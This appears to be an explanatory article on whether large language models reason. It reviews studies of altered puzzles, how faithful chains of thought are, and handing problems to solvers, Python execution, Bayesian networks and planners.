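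One of their problems changes the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a sheep, and the contestant should switch to win the car. In the new version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell from the other, and the host reveals the ordinary one. If the contestant first chose the special sheep (probability 1/3), the host had to reveal the ordinary sheep. If the contestant chose the car (also 1/3), the host would have revealed the ordinary sheep only half the time. The contestant cannot have chosen the ordinary sheep, since the host revealed it behind another door. The chance that the first door hides the special sheep is therefore (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, and the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", the solution to the classic problem, which is hard to explain except by memory.

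Avena and colleagues used only 20 counterintuitive problems, and some stronger models recognised the originals despite the disguise. The average score on those problems was 0.59, compared with 0.96 on textbook exercises, but ChatGPT 5.4 with thinking switched on scored 0.84. When the researchers added a wrong answer with an argument that another model had produced, average performance fell by 34%, and models with a chain of thought had no clear advantage.

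Earlier models had similar problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives o1's response to a version of the Linda problem as an example of "reasoning delirium". In this version, the model is told that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether that or her being a bank teller is more probable. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 42% to 90%, but typing errors in the questions lowered it to 70%. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so even the 2026 results may overstate how easily its best model goes wrong.

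### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A chain of thought may not accurately record how the model solved the problem, so reading it can't replace tests that change a question's wording. Quanta Magazine's essay on AI reasoning reports that between 30% and 60% of the steps in some models' chains had very little effect on the answer. The figures come from *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), who have since updated the paper with newer models.

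To measure a step's influence, the researchers slightly alter the numbers in it, ask the model for its answer at that point, and record how much its confidence in its original final answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two changes. Suppose altering a step lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are altered. The score is (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155. The model hardly relied on that step, but would have done so if the earlier steps had been wrong.

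Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some steps in which a model appeared to check its own work were also decorative.

The essay adds that removing half the steps barely hurts performance. This is true of the lowest-scoring half, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly ruins accuracy. The smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B, trained on shortened chains, kept its 88% accuracy on MATH while using 488 tokens per answer instead of 732. That is a reduction of one third, though the paper calls it 66%.

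*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that a meaningful step can score low if the model already has enough information to answer, particularly on an easy problem. The paper also examines wrong answers, most of which were not yet settled when the model began to write. Models without thinking were committed to the wrong answer from the start in only 1–3% of wrong responses, and the thinking model in 12.4%.

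Other experiments suggest the wording of the steps can matter little. According to Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct chains of reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps, which suggests extra computation alone sometimes helps. Researchers interviewed for the essay accept that findings on smaller open models may not apply to the best commercial ones, whose makers do not publish the raw chains.

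The steps a model writes may not be the reason for its answer. This matters little for a proof, which anyone can check however the model found it, but it matters to someone who wants to know why a model recommended a particular investment.

### Failures that users cannot see

In the 2026 interview, Jeanine Sinanan-Singh, Appen's director of generative AI research, rather than Roth, explains how to test for reasoning. She describes the company's approach as closer to falsification. Researchers change names, numbers or other features of a problem and see whether the model still succeeds. Failure can expose pattern matching, but she warns that success does not prove reasoning. Appen is also exploring tasks written by people, in which nobody can tell which evidence is irrelevant until they have solved the problem. That would make it harder for a model to succeed by recognising a familiar trick.

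Roth wants deployed systems to be monitored and verified while they are running, because their users often don't know the right answer. Every experiment described above relies on someone who does. If a program combines figures from several internal databases into a financial analysis, a wrong total looks just like a right one. A good score before release shows how often the system was right on the test questions, but not whether today's total is correct.

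Appen's summary does not specify how those checks would work. One option, based on the token bias study, would be to ask the system the same question in two wordings. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the system can warn the user without having to identify the correct answer. This check would miss mistakes the system makes both times, such as counting billing accounts when the user meant subscribers.

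## Does handing the work to a solver help, and why?

Roth was pairing learned models with solvers twenty years before his talks on LLMs. *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks* (Roth and Yih, 2004) applied structured inference to a program that extracts from news articles who lives where, who works for whom and who killed whom. One classifier, a model that assigns labels, labels each name as a person, a place or an organisation. Another labels how two names are related. Roth and Yih trained the two separately, so neither uses the other's output.

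In an example with invented probabilities, two classifiers label the sentence "Austin was born in Dallas". The name classifier gives "Austin" 0.6 for place and 0.4 for person, and "Dallas" 0.9 for place and 0.1 for person. The relation classifier gives 0.7 to "born in", 0.2 to "located in" and 0.1 to no relation. Choosing the most likely label each time produces a contradiction, because the name classifier labels Austin a place but "born in" requires a person.

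To prevent this, Roth and Yih add rules. "Born in" requires a person and then a place, and "located in" requires two places. A label with probability p gets a penalty of −log p, so less likely labels get larger penalties, and breaking a rule gets an infinite penalty (in practice, a very large number). The solver then looks for the combination with the lowest total penalty. The table shows the combination the separate classifiers would choose, followed by the three lowest-penalty combinations that obey the rules.

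| "Austin" | Relation | "Dallas" | Product of probabilities | Cost before rules | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| place | born in | place | 0.378 | 0.97 | no |
| person | born in | place | 0.252 | 1.38 | yes |
| place | located in | place | 0.108 | 2.23 | yes |
| place | none | place | 0.054 | 2.92 | yes |

The solver chooses the second row, and the relation classifier's high score corrects the label on "Austin". But the rules guarantee only that the labels are consistent, not that they are true, so the solver can also introduce errors. If the name classifier had given "Austin" 0.9 for place and 0.1 for person, "located in" would win by 0.162 to 0.063, and the solver would replace a correct relation with a false one.

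Roth and Yih tested the method on 1,437 sentences. The F1 score, which combines the share of relations found with the share of findings that are correct, rose from 77.6 to 81.7 for killings and from 48.2 to 56.2 for "located in". The rules used in joint inference also eliminated cases where a relation was correctly identified but one of the names had a wrong label, which made up between 5% and 25% of correctly identified relations without it. A user could also add a rule later without retraining. When Roth and Yih specified that a sentence definitely described a killing, the score for killings rose to 86.2. The general problem is intractable, but commercial software solved these cases quickly.

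Roth now recommends handing the work to a solver, which keeps the division between learned judgement and exact search. But in 2004 people wrote the rules once for each task, and the learned models supplied only the probabilities. Now the LLM also writes the variables and constraints for each new problem. A bad probability in the old system could be outweighed by better ones, but the solver strictly enforces any wrong constraint the LLM writes.

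### One program, run two ways

Handing a problem to a solver might help because code is more precise than English, so writing the problem as code could lead the model to a better solution. Or the benefit could come from having a computer run the code. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which Roth co-authored, separated these two explanations.

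The researchers gave each problem to a model in three ways. In the language route, the model reasoned in words and could not use code. The simulation route changed the notation by having the model write a Python program and then work out in words what the program would return. In the execution route, a computer ran that same program, so the only difference from simulation was what carried out the steps.

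The 1,113 problems covered 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and NP-hard optimisation. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted every problem three times. Accuracy was 17.21% in language, 17.37% in simulation and 48.84% in execution. The gap between language and simulation was 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), so the change of notation made no detectable difference. Running the code added 31.47 points over simulation (29.20 to 33.71).

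Since simulation and execution used the same programs, the results can be split by which of them was right:

| | Python right | Python wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation right** | 15.76% | 1.61% |
| **Simulation wrong** | 33.08% | 49.55% |

In 33.08% of cases, Python reached the right answer and the model simulating the same program did not. Tong and colleagues call these execution wins. They call the reverse cases recoveries, which made up 1.61%, and the difference between the two figures is the 31.47-point gap. When Python reached the right answer, the model did too only about a third of the time. When Python failed, the model was right in about 3% of cases, and it may sometimes have ignored the program and solved the problem directly.

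Just over half the gap comes from six NP-hard tasks, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. On these, accuracy rose from 16.8% in simulation to 69.7% in execution. These problems were small enough for a computer to search.

The evidence that notation doesn't matter is weaker than the evidence about execution. Tong and colleagues prove that code is never worse than language in a simple linear model, but they assume that the extra wording in natural language carries no information about the answer. They also translated programs back into English and gave the translations to models as reasoning. Overall, the models did about as well with these as with reasoning originally written in English. But in a further test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the translations did worse in every setting, by between 4.5 and 13.3 points.

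### The program can be wrong

The execution route still failed on 51% of attempts, though some of those failures seem to come from a fault in the test. On ten of the 40 tasks, including some sorting and scheduling tasks, every model scored zero by every route, even with Python. Models that solved most of the NP-hard problems should be able to write a sorting program, so their programs' output probably didn't match the format the scoring software expected. These ten tasks account for nearly a fifth of the execution route's failures.

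Most of the others probably began with the program. Tong and colleagues classified the failures, leaving out cases where a program ran but the scoring software could not read its output. In 70% of the rest, the program ran and returned a wrong answer. Another 12% crashed, 9% had syntax errors and 9% ran out of time. The system can tell from a crash that something is wrong, but not from a wrong answer.

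*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) shows that much depends on how the model writes the problem down. GPT-4o solved 28% of a set of zebra puzzles with a chain of thought and 38% by writing Python. With one worked example that turned each sentence of a puzzle into a constraint, it solved 72%. Letting the model rewrite programs with syntax errors up to ten times hardly helped on these puzzles.

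Translation was much harder when the problem relied on things the text left unsaid. On a test of drawing conclusions from everyday scientific facts, GPT-4o scored 82% with a chain of thought and 27% when it had to write the facts in Prolog, a logic programming language. He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem needs a lot of search and leaves little implicit. The problems that meet Roth's strict definition of reasoning are roughly of this kind.

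GPT-4o and the six models in the main three-route study are well behind today's best. Tong and colleagues tested two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in language, 41.4% in simulation and 54.0% in execution, a much smaller gain than in the main study. Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but those figures cover 330 answers in language, 158 in simulation and only 138 in execution.

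If every missing answer counts as a failure, Opus scores 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, with execution the lowest. GPT-5.4 still scores higher in execution (50.0%) than in language (42.6%) when counted the same way. The paper says its results "generally hold" for frontier models, but only the GPT-5.4 figures give that claim much support.

### Delegating a probability

Many decisions have no answer that a program can derive. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which Roth also co-authored, extends the division of labour to these cases. The LLM describes what matters to the decision, and a Bayesian network, which combines probabilities by fixed rules, computes how likely each outcome is.

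Suppose a council is deciding whether to build a charging station at a particular site. The LLM first lists factors that could matter, such as road access and existing chargers nearby, with the possible values of each. It then rates 128 random combinations of values on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The software fits a probability to each value so that the combined results match those ratings as closely as possible. It combines the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on with this formula:

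P = (p₁ × p₂ × …) / [(p₁ × p₂ × …) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…]

If good road access has a probability of 0.8 and a rival charger nearby has 0.3, the result is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If the description doesn't mention rival chargers, the software averages the results with and without one. If having no rival nearby is assigned 0.7, the result without one is about 90%, and the average is (63% + 90%)/2, or about 77%.

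Feng and colleagues tested BIRD on 350 pairs of conditions that favoured the same outcome. People had judged which condition favoured it more strongly, or whether the two were equal. BIRD, using versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, matched these judgments with an F1 score of 0.59. Models that estimated the probabilities directly, including GPT-4, scored between 0.23 and 0.31, below the 0.33 expected from guessing.

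Most of the improvement came from breaking the question into factors. With Llama 3.1, counting the share of factors in favour of an outcome scored 0.53, and the fitted probabilities raised that to 0.59. In choosing the more likely of two outcomes, BIRD beat a chain of thought by 1.5 to 1.7 points on all three datasets with Llama 3.1, but lost on two of the three with Llama 2. The formula treats the factors as independent, so if the LLM listed "busy road" and "heavy traffic" separately, the network would count nearly the same fact twice.

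Unlike a constraint solver, the network does not guarantee a correct answer, but a user can see which factors led to a result and change their weights. Feng and colleagues suggest passing the probabilities to an integer linear program when a council has to choose several sites within a budget or other limits, which returns the method to structured inference.

### Kambhampati's verifiers and Van den Broeck's constraints

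Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory ran the experiments with irrelevant chains of thought, also wants LLMs to work with symbolic programs, but he would have the programs check the LLM's ideas, while Roth would have them find the answer. The abstract of Kambhampati's talk in the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?* (2025) proposes "LLM-Modulo" systems, in which an LLM generates ideas freely and a model-based program vets them.

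Unlike a complete solver, a verifier can't show that no valid plan exists if the LLM never proposes one. Both need a correct formal description of the problem.

In his conference keynote *Symbolic Reasoning about Large Language Models*, Guy Van den Broeck (2025) of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued for building symbolic algorithms into the architecture of language models. As the LLM generates text, his system Ctrl-G multiplies the LLM's probability for each possible next word by the chance that the finished text will satisfy a given constraint. A smaller model estimates that chance, because calculating it with the LLM would be intractable. Any word that makes the constraint impossible to satisfy gets a probability of zero.

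One constraint in Van den Broeck's slides is to use "frisbee", "caught" and "dog" in that order. GPT-4.1 mini put "dog" before "caught". Ctrl-G followed the order, but one of its sentences was "A pair of frisbee players are caught in a dog fight". As with Roth and Yih's rules, the guarantee covers only the stated constraint.

### Can training replace the solver?

The main argument against delegating to a solver is that reasoning models are learning to do the search themselves. The strongest evidence is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with newer models. It compares LLMs without tools to programs built for planning, using 360 tasks generated for the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved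 none.

When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, a small drop for a test that removes nearly all the familiar wording. However, the model recognised four of the eight puzzle types from their structure.

The tasks were already in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, so the LLMs had nothing to translate. They succeeded at the part Roth would give to a solver, which the models that simulated their own programs did badly.

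Planners still have practical advantages. They often finish within seconds on one processor core, while an LLM of this size needs a cluster of specialised chips. Every plan they return is also valid, whereas Corrêa and colleagues needed a separate program to identify the LLM's valid plans. Which system did better depended on the type of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 planetary-rover tasks, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. Choosing the better of the two for each type of task, with hindsight, would have solved 279 tasks. The researchers counted any valid plan as a solution, and they say that planners keep a decisive lead when the task is to find the shortest plan.

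Whether a planner helps depends heavily on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had LLMs translate an English description into PDDL, correct it over several rounds and pass it to a planner. On four sets of planning problems, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 7–49% to 90–100%. Gemini 3 Flash already solved about 97% alone, and the planner made no difference. On hard versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the planner lowered Gemini's score from 76% to 68%.

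La Malfa and colleagues found little or no benefit for either model in scheduling meetings and trips, although He and Wang had found large gains on constraint puzzles. The choice of formal language may explain part of the difference. La Malfa and colleagues used PDDL, which describes sequences of actions and is awkward for stating that two appointments must not overlap, while He and Wang used a Python library made for constraints. Some of the reference answers for trips were also ambiguous about how to count travel days.

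Giving an ordinary model a code interpreter is a cheaper alternative to training a reasoning model. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) compared four ordinary models with related reasoning models on eight tasks. With an interpreter and two worked examples, three of the four ordinary models did better on average than their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek V3 averaged 67.2%, against 54.7% for DeepSeek R1.

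But R1 beat V3 on all three formal tasks (competition mathematics, zebra puzzles and a number game). V3's advantage came from tasks such as correcting typing errors and writing text to exact specifications. The examples also mattered, since V3 averaged only 47.3% with the interpreter alone. Zhang and colleagues make a good case for code as a general aid that takes few resources, but their DeepSeek results favour training for the kinds of problems Roth recommends giving to solvers.

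Developers can also train a model to use a solver. *SAT-RL* (2026) first shows a model worked solutions that call a solver, then uses reinforcement learning to reward successful use of the solver on generated problems with checkable answers. The trained models improved on logic tasks like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. This training gives the model practice in writing problems down correctly. In the three-route study, that step probably caused most of the failures when Python ran the code.
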